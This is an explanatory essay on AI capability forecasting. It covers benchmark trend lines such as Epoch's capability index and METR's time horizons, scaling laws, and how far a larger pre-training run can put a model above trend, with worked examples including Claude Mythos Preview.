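# Why a new pre-training run can put an AI model above the benchmark trend line

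## How language models are trained and how their progress is charted

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new models every few weeks, and testers score them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Forecasters often project AI progress by plotting the scores of successive leading models against their release dates, drawing a straight line through them and extending it. Most new leading models land close to the line. Occasionally one lands well above it, and a common explanation is that its developer started from a new, larger pre-training run. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of building a model.

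### From pre-training to a finished model

Pre-training begins with a neural network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. The developer feeds it a very large body of text and code. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming conventions and much else that helps with prediction. Developers track this progress with the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the network's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. A lower loss means better predictions. A network that typically gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a loss of about 2.1, the natural logarithm of 8.

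This stage produces a base model. It holds most of the finished system's knowledge, but it is awkward to use because it continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. All later training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research organisation Epoch AI notes that the recent speed-up it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking works well, and that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

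Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, developers have also trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. This working uses computation every time someone uses the model, in addition to the computation used in training, and more of it usually improves the answer. One base model can therefore be used in several products with different scores.

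Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. About two are used to make the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. Training a network of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If only part of the network processes each token, only the parameters in that part count. If a developer keeps the parameter and token counts secret, outsiders can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Raw FLOP counts leave out improvements in method, so analysts also use effective compute, which multiplies the raw count by the efficiency gains from better algorithms and data since a reference year. For example, if new methods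 reach the same loss with a third of the operations, a run with the same raw FLOP count as before has three times the effective compute.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

Benchmarks are needed to measure how capable the finished model is, but each works only over a limited range. Early language models would all have scored zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, even though some were far better than others. Two strong models may both get nearly everything right on an old test of common sense, and the small difference between their scores could come from luck or from errors in the answer key. Practitioners call such a benchmark saturated. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a single benchmark usually can't show a five-year trend.

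### Joining the benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The approach resembles one used in educational testing to compare pupils who sat different papers. If enough models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is, and a statistician can then place a model that was tested only on the hard one.

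The link between capability and score is an S-shaped logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores climb as capability rises. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%.

Two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4, illustrate the slope in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08, so the same increase takes about 35 points.

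The formula also quantifies saturation. At a score of p, one extra ECI point raises the expected score by roughly α × p × (1 − p). On ARC-AGI, that is about five percentage points for a model scoring 50%, but only about one for a model scoring 95%, which ordinary noise can easily hide. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a toy example in which a middling score determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. That fivefold loss of precision is probably an overestimate, because the essay assumes noise of the same size at every score. Epoch assumes that noise shrinks towards both ends of the scale, which makes the loss a little over twofold.

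Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. The benchmark scores alone cannot fix the scale, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports the other models relative to them with a 90% interval. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. An ECI is meaningful only in comparison with another model's, and the distance between two models can change slightly because new data change the whole fit. For example, Gemini 3 Pro stood at 153.99 in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and at 153.06 in a later set.

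The ECI calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the roughly linear rise in ECI scores over time is not an assumption of the method.

A single overall score hides uneven skills. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering despite a lower overall score. A high ECI also does not show how useful a model is at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

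### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more tangible unit, the time a skilled human takes to do a task. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, measured in human working time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. It runs the AI model on each task several times, then fits another logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

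The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, though people often misread them as how long the model can work unattended. The model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its success rate also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest inconsistently. The people timed were also new to each task, so their times are closer to a new contractor's than to those of someone who knows the code.

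Horizons have grown too much to show clearly on an ordinary chart. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a range from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of more than 1,400. On an axis marked in equal hours, every model before 2024 would appear close to zero. A logarithmic axis gives each doubling the same height, whether from one minute to two or from six hours to twelve, so anything that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line. This axis also suits the data. When METR compared fits for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve matched them much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

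METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its collection had few very long tasks. It has since added harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours.

### Drawing the line, and how steep it is now

The ECI is already a linear scale, so Epoch AI plots it directly against release date. It keeps only frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model in their group on the day they came out. This matters because developers also release many small, cheap models. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, within two days of gpt-oss-20b, which scored 137. An average of the two would reflect OpenAI's product range more than the limit of what AI could do. Epoch then fits a straight line to the frontier models' scores,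 minimizing the total squared error.

Epoch fits two trend lines, using scores it collected up to 1 September 2026. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The estimate of how much progress has sped up depends partly on how the data is split. Epoch's current split by type of model makes the newer line more than twice as steep as the older one. Its earlier analysis found a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model came out.

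METR's line has steepened too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an updated doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since GPT-2. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is growth of about tenfold a year, compared with less than fourfold over the whole period.

The two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, that conversion gives a doubling every 4.3 months, a little slower than METR's latest figure.

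METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure is based on Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and is not comparable with the public scores.

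Epoch's reasoning line is fitted to 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All of them lie within about 2.2 points of the line, or roughly eight weeks of progress, partly because a line fitted to 13 points will naturally pass near them. The models come from three companies and have different base models and post-training, and five are "Pro" versions, which use extra computation on each answer. The line reflects only the combined effect of base model, post-training and computation per answer.

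If dozens of separate improvements to data, algorithms, post-training and answer-time reasoning usually add up to something close to a straight line, it is puzzling for one model to land far above it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, prompted the question. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, though he doubts that reading.

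## Measuring how far a model is ahead of the trend

A model's gap above trend is its score minus the trend line's value on its release date. Dividing the gap by the slope of the line converts it into time:

lead in months = 12 × (score − trend value) / (points gained per year)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026 and scored 161.7 on the ECI. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at 160.1 that day and rising by about 14 points a year, so the model was 1.6 points, or roughly six weeks, ahead. A model can also set a record while behind the trend. Gemini 3 Pro took the top score in November 2025 with 153.1, which was a point below the line, or nearly four weeks behind.

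Ideally, the trend line excludes the model being measured, because a least-squares line shifts towards every point it includes, and most strongly towards those at either end. Suppose a model scores 5.8 points above a line fitted to its eight predecessors. If all nine releases are evenly spaced, refitting the line to include the new model shrinks the gap to 3.6 points. Epoch's line includes GPT-5.5 Pro, so it slightly understates that model's lead.

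### Three figures for one model

Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos Preview, all on its own AECI scale, give three different answers to how big the jump was.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Height above the trend line | 5.8 points ÷ 13.6 points a year | 5.1 months |
| Gain over the previous record-setter | 8 points ÷ 15.7 points a year | 6.1 months |
| Ratio of slopes × elapsed time | 4.28 × 2 months | 8.6 months |

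The height is the gap above trend, measured from a line Anthropic fitted to its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The gain, from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview, is read from Anthropic's chart and could easily be off by a point. The two slopes, 13.6 and 15.7, come from separate fits.

A model's gain over its predecessor includes the progress that the trend already predicted. In the two months between the announcements, a trend of 13.6 points a year would have added 2.3 points. Subtracting that from the 8-point gain leaves 5.7 points, almost exactly the height above trend that Anthropic calculated, which suggests that Opus 4.6 was close to the line. If Opus 4.6 had been three points below the line, Mythos Preview's gain would have been three points bigger, but its height above trend would have been the same. Comparing a model with its predecessor therefore makes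 the model look further ahead when the predecessor was below the trend.

The ratio of slopes measures how much faster scores rise after a chosen breakpoint. Anthropic fits one straight segment to its frontier models on each side of the breakpoint and divides the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. Multiplying this ratio by the elapsed time should give the same result as dividing the gain over the predecessor by the earlier slope, since the later slope is that gain divided by the elapsed time. The result is larger because 67.4 points a year for two months is a rise of 11 points, while the chart appears to show 8. Either the chart reading is too low or the fitted segments meet somewhat below Opus 4.6's actual score.

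The ratio also depends heavily on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model one month after Opus 4.6 instead of two, the slope between them would have doubled, while the height above the line would have grown only from 5.7 points to 6.9. The ratio also changes with the breakpoint. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, because an earlier breakpoint averages the last big step with some ordinary ones. Of the three results in the table, the five-month lead is the best one to compare with other models' leads.

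### What a point is worth in months

Even a model's height above the trend line has no fixed value in months, because converting points to months means dividing by the slope of whichever line is chosen. Eight ECI points equal 16 months of progress at the 6 points a year of Epoch's non-reasoning line, but 7 months at the 14 points a year of its reasoning line. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which split the same index at April 2024, found about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it, so eight points would equal 12 months or a little over 6. Commentators could therefore describe the same rise as anything from about 6 to 16 months of progress without making an arithmetic error.

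The current reasoning line rises 14 points a year, so a model one year ahead of the trend would score 14 points above the line, and a model two years ahead would score 28 points above it. A two-year leap would require a single release to cover the 28-point gap between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134) and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162). Even a one-year leap is more than six times the largest deviation from the line among the 13 models that define it.

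How far ahead a model appears also depends on where the trend line's data ends. Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". A developer that moves at METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old speed for a year ends up 0.9 years ahead of the old line, even if none of its models made a sudden jump. A claim that a model is a year ahead of trend therefore means little without the dates of the models used to fit the trend.

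### Years of earlier progress

The research group AI Impacts applied the same kind of conversion to the history of technology, hoping to learn how often progress is abrupt. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have needed 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. As a formula:

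discontinuity = (new value − previous value) / past rate − years elapsed

Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress does not count as a jump. For Mythos Preview, it gives 6.1 months minus 2, or about 4 months. AI Impacts starts from the previous record itself, so its measure still depends on how good that record was. It calls a discontinuity "substantial" at ten years or more and "large" at a hundred years or more.

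The past rate depends on the shape of the past trend. Suppose a record doubled from 50 to 100 over ten years and then reached 200 a year later. If the past trend was linear, at five units a year, the new record represents 20 years of progress in one year, and the discontinuity is 19 years. If the trend was exponential, doubling every ten years, the discontinuity is only nine years and falls short of the threshold. AI Impacts leans towards an exponential in ambiguous cases and generally does not look for more complicated curves.

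How far ahead of a trend something appears can depend heavily on the curve used for the trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's ships of the line. Against a linear or exponential trend in their size, the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years early. But their growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it becomes vertical at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. Against the hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. That was about all the time left before the curve became vertical, so even a far bigger ship could not have been much further ahead of the trend.

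Splitting a history into several trends can have the opposite effect. Land speed records show no jump of more than ten years against a single straight line, but AI Impacts found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years after dividing the same history into several linear trends. To guard against such artefacts, a researcher judged whether each discontinuity was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. Of the 63 discontinuities in the 2020 tally, only 15 were judged robust, and ten of those were large. Even these are weak evidence of how common jumps are in general, because the project sought out technologies that people already suspected of having jumped.

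The shape of the AI trend is not settled either. When Epoch AI tested eight candidate curves, a pair of straight lines predicted the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index best overall, but on each measure several upward-bending curves did nearly as well. A model that is above a straight trend line could fall on one of those curves.

### How the scale creates or hides a jump

Changing the size of the unit doesn't change a model's lead in months. If Epoch doubled every distance on its index, a lead of 8 points on a trend of 14 points a year would become 16 points on a trend of 28, which is still seven months. A scale that stretches some parts of the range more than others can distort the result.

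Percentage scores are a poor measure of how far a model is ahead of the trend, because the same gain in ability adds fewer percentage points when a benchmark is nearly saturated. On ARC-AGI, a rise of five index points from 145.4 adds 24 percentage points to the expected score, while a rise of ten from 155.4 adds less than ten. The ratio of two percentages exaggerates progress at the low end. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini scored 19% on FrontierMath at its medium setting, more than double the 8% that GPT-5 nano scored at its high setting. The difference between them is 3.2 index points, which is less than three months of progress at today's rate.

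Plotting time horizons in hours on a linear axis makes steady exponential growth look like a jump. For example, models released four months apart might have time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Extending the increase from four hours to eight would predict 12 hours for the next model, so the 16-hour model would seem far ahead. On a logarithmic axis, it is exactly on trend. Gaps on that axis are measured in doublings. A model with a 32-hour horizon where the line predicts 16 is one doubling ahead, or four months in this series. The capability scores of Ho and colleagues closely track the logarithm of the time horizon, so a real jump should be about the same size on both measures.

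The results can depend on small choices within one measure. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend for tasks that models complete half the time, but on the trend or slightly below it for tasks that they complete 80% of the time. Neither difference was large enough to mean much, but someone could have cited the first chart as evidence of a jump or the second as evidence of a plateau.

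### Error bars

Uncertainty in a model's score makes its lead over the trend uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro's score runs from 159.0 to 164.9. Even if the trend line were known perfectly, the model could have been anywhere from one month behind it to four months ahead.

Epoch also publishes an interval for the next record-setting model, which combines the uncertainty in the line with the usual scatter around it. On GPT-5.5 Pro's release date, the interval ran from 157.2 to 164.8, so a new record-setter would have had to beat the line by about 4.7 points, or four months, to land above it. The interval widens as the line extends past the last model in the fit. By 3 December 2026, the line had reached 168.8 and the top of the interval 175.0, so a model would have needed a lead of more than five months to land above the interval. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a later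 switch, on 4 November, to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates, which may change the interval's width.

Estimates are least certain for a model far above the trend, because most tests are too easy for it. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks could not determine Mythos Preview's score precisely for this reason. It refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and described the resulting error bars for the model as "quite large". It considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could overstate or understate the model's strengths. The five-month lead is a central estimate, and the true lead could be much shorter or longer.

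### Outlier, level shift and slope change

We can't tell from a model's lead at one moment what will happen next. In the table below, the old trend gains one point a month, and something unusual happens in month 3.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 |
| Outlier | 100 | 101 | 102 | 108 | 104 | 105 | 106 |
| Level shift | 100 | 101 | 102 | 108 | 109 | 110 | 111 |
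| Slope change | 100 | 101 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 |

An outlier is a single score far from the line, after which later models return to it. A level shift is a one-time rise after which progress continues at the old rate, so the gap here stays at five points. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Here the rate doubles, so the gap starts at one point and grows by one point each month. In month 3, the outlier and the level shift have the same score, so no analysis of that score alone can tell them apart. By month 12, the outlier series is at 112, the level shift at 117 and the slope change at 122.

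Frontier charts make outliers harder to recognise because they omit every model that doesn't set a record. In the outlier series, such a chart would show 108 in month 3 and then nothing until a model scored 109 in month 9. A reader would see a jump followed by a stall, although the underlying models improved every month. A chart of record ship sizes would show the same pattern after the *Great Eastern*, because by many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

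Real cases can combine the patterns. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off rise and a faster trend. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning model came out, the reasoning line stood 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. Progress of that size would take about nine months at the old rate and four at the new one, and the gap has grown since. In AI Impacts' historical data, 15 of 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. AI Impacts described this as a quick observation that needed checking. Its own procedure is more cautious, keeping the old rate after one jump and starting a new trend only after two in a row.

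## What a larger pre-training run buys, in years of progress

A developer that multiplies its pre-training compute by ten gets a base model with a lower loss and, after post-training, a more capable product. The product's distance above the trend line depends on how quickly loss falls with compute, how much a lower loss improves task performance, and how much of that improvement the trend already predicted. Researchers understand the link between compute and loss much better than the link between loss and task performance, so any estimate in years of progress is rough.

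### From compute to loss

The best-known formula dates from 2022, when researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because the next word can't always be predicted. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The researchers estimated E at 1.69, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model the team built with it.

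Pre-training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger network (N) and more text (D). With the best split, the reducible loss (everything above E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and removing half takes roughly 90 times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also uses the 90-times figure.

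Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by about 30%, but the total loss would fall by only 4%, to about 1.86. If the developer ran out of text and spent the whole increase on parameters, the reducible loss would fall by only about 18%, because the part caused by limited data would not change.

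These values belong to one training recipe and one collection of text, and the law covers only pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends the idea to a joint law for pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best recipe used about 20% of its compute for reinforcement learning in models with 50 million parameters, and about 28% in models with 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so the pattern may not hold for them. If it does, a developer that puts its whole budget increase into pre-training improves its model less than it could have for the same money.

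### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A 4% lower loss sounds like a poor return on ten times the compute, but small improvements compound over long tasks. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole task. The model then completes n steps with probability p^n, and the number of steps it completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

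Raising reliability per step from 99% to 99.5% increases n from about 69 to about 138. The model can then handle tasks twice as long, but a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point, which is easy to miss.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula and then show how real models depart from it. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, and larger models kept the total correct for longer. The best model tested, Qwen3-32B, still got through 15 turns without an error in less than half of its attempts.

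Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Training the models to reason before answering fixed this, but making them bigger did not. Without writing out its working, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, completed more than 100. A large gain on long tasks can therefore come from post-training alone.

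The reliability formula correctly predicts that more compute helps, but it probably understates how much. Fogelson and colleagues show that when errors are rare, a model's error rate on a task is roughly proportional to its reducible loss. Halving the error rate, and so doubling n, would then take about 90 times the compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found a much stronger effect when they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method stays the same and the compute varies. Time horizons rose roughly as compute to the power 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8, and 90 times would multiply it by nearly eight. Larger models may also recover from more of their mistakes and complete kinds of steps that smaller models cannot do at all.

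The evidence for that exponent is limited to 30 data points from two model families. Many of the horizons are estimates from benchmark scores, and the line flattens for the largest models. Some of the flattening is probably because Llama's training text stayed the same size while the network grew from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. After Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, a straight line fitted better than before, though a slight curve still fitted best.

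A 2.8-fold increase in time horizon is about one and a half doublings. That would take a little over five months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or almost ten months at the average doubling time since GPT-2, which is 196 days.

### Effective compute and capability

Forecasters usually assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to a capability index. Effective compute counts software gains as extra compute. If it grows exponentially, capability rises in a straight line over time, like the trend line on Epoch AI's chart.

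Ho and colleagues measured this effect in three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Within a generation the algorithms and data are the same, so differences in capability should come from compute. On average, ten times the compute added about 9 points on the ECI's present scale, or 0.7 years of progress at the frontier's average speed in their data. The gains ranged from half a year for Llama 3.1 to about ten months for Llama 2, and they could not explain why Llama 3.1 gained so little.

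A much larger sample supports the straight line, at least for one benchmark. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It converted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. Log-odds are a suitable measure because they rise linearly with capability under the ECI's logistic curve. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, which would take a model from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

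Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models in that study, but models with similar compute could still differ widely. After adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match models at the 90th percentile.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, avoided much of this scatter by focusing on the best post-trained models at each level of pre-training compute. They used data from thousands of models to estimate the 98th percentile of scores on six benchmarks. On each benchmark, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute fit this percentile well. Base models' scores followed compute less closely, and some base models scored lower than others trained with less compute. More pre-training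 therefore seems to raise the scores a model can reach after good post-training more reliably than it raises the base model's scores.

### From a compute step to years above trend

Suppose physical training compute on the trend grows g-fold a year and effective compute grows G-fold, which means that software contributes a factor of G/g. A new model has k times its predecessor's physical compute and arrives t years later. By then, software has improved by a factor of (G/g)^t, so the new model has k × (G/g)^t times its predecessor's effective compute. Staying on trend required only G^t. Dividing one by the other leaves k/g^t, the excess over what the trend called for. Since the trend takes one year to multiply effective compute by G, the excess is worth

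years above trend = (ln k − t × ln g) / ln G

The number of index points per tenfold increase in compute cancels out, because a higher number would raise the model's score and the slope of the trend line by the same factor.

A common pair of values is g = 4.5 and G = 10. With these values, a run with ten times the compute after half a year lands 0.67 years (eight months) above trend, and a run with 100 times the compute after one year lands 1.35 years above it. Ten times the compute after 18 months gives a lead of only a week, because compute on trend would have grown 9.5-fold in that time. A model released a year after its predecessor with no increase in compute would land almost eight months below trend.

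The timing of a run therefore matters as much as its size. A tenfold step puts a model above the trend line only if it comes within about a year and a half of the previous run. It is then unclear why a developer would wait and then take such a large step.

Turning the formula round gives the compute step that a particular lead requires:

k = G^(years above trend) × g^t

A model released six months after its predecessor needs about 21 times as much compute to be one year above trend. If it is released a year after its predecessor, it needs 450 times as much to be two years above trend. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 450 times that would be more than 2 × 10²⁹. Even with compute growing fivefold a year, developers would need almost four years to reach that level. A two-year lead is possible in theory, but extra pre-training compute alone is unlikely to produce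 one.

### How fast effective compute grows

The values 4.5 and 10 appear in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which multiplies 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute by a threefold gain from better algorithms. The product is 13.5, which the paper reports as "over 10x". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, then rounds down to 10 as a conservative estimate.

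The growth rate of physical compute is fairly well established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts it at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about the same rate. Raising g from 4.5 to 5 while keeping G at 10 would reduce a tenfold run's lead after six months from 0.67 to 0.65 years.

Estimates of software progress differ much more, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold from time horizons. Ho and colleagues get 6-fold from capability scores, with results from individual Llama families ranging from 1-fold to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, counting better data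 and post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates into a 2.5-fold gain, but the main one concerns the compute needed to run a model, which can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train it.

The table applies the formula to several of these estimates, with g fixed at 4.5.

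| Annual software gain | G | Lead from 10× compute after 6 months | Lead from 100× compute after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 7.2 | 9.4 months | 18.9 months |
| 2.2× (implied by G = 10) | 10 | 8.1 months | 16.2 months |
| 3.5× (Whitfill and colleagues) | 16 | 6.7 months | 13.5 months |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 27 | 5.6 months | 11.3 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 45 | 4.9 months | 9.8 months |

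Faster software progress shrinks the lead because the trend line is steeper, so the same excess compute represents less time. G = 10 allows for software gains of only 2.2-fold a year, which is less than most of these estimates. It also leaves out post-training, which the models on Epoch AI's and METR's charts have had. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training adds another threefold gain a year, which would bring total growth to more than thirtyfold a year. The lower rows of the table are therefore a better guide to those charts. A tenfold run after six months is more likely to give a lead of five to seven months than one of eight.

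Estimating the lead from time horizons gives a similar result and doesn't require an estimate of G. A run with ten times the compute of its predecessor six months earlier has 4.7 times the compute expected from the trend. If time horizon grows as compute to the power of 0.45, as Whitfill and colleagues found, the new model's time horizon would be about twice the trend value. That is a lead of 3.6 months at METR's latest doubling time, or about six and a half months at the average doubling time since GPT-2.

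### What could change the estimate

The formula gives the new model's lead if its predecessor was exactly on trend. If the predecessor was three months behind, the lead is three months smaller, and the increase in compute may only bring the developer back to the trend line.

Software is a larger source of error. The derivation assumes that the new run uses average software for its date, but training recipes vary. If a run is q times as efficient as the trend, its lead changes by ln q / ln G years. When G is 10, a run half as efficient as the trend loses 3.6 months. If it is 4.7 times less efficient, a tenfold step after six months only reaches the trend line. The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found corresponds to 1.6 years, more than the lead from a hundredfold run. Unless the developer discloses the compute, an unusually good model is therefore weak evidence of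 an unusually large run.

Returns to compute may also diminish at the top of the range, as the bending curve for time horizons suggests. The next tenfold increase in compute would then add fewer points than the last one, and the formula would overstate the lead. Poor post-training or a shortage of text would have the same effect.

Slower growth in compute would put large runs further above the trend. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and expects it to reach a practical limit of around nine months in about 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so overall growth could slow unless developers add chips faster. If compute growth, g, fell to 3-fold a year while software kept improving 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold run after six months would be 11 months ahead of the new, flatter trend.

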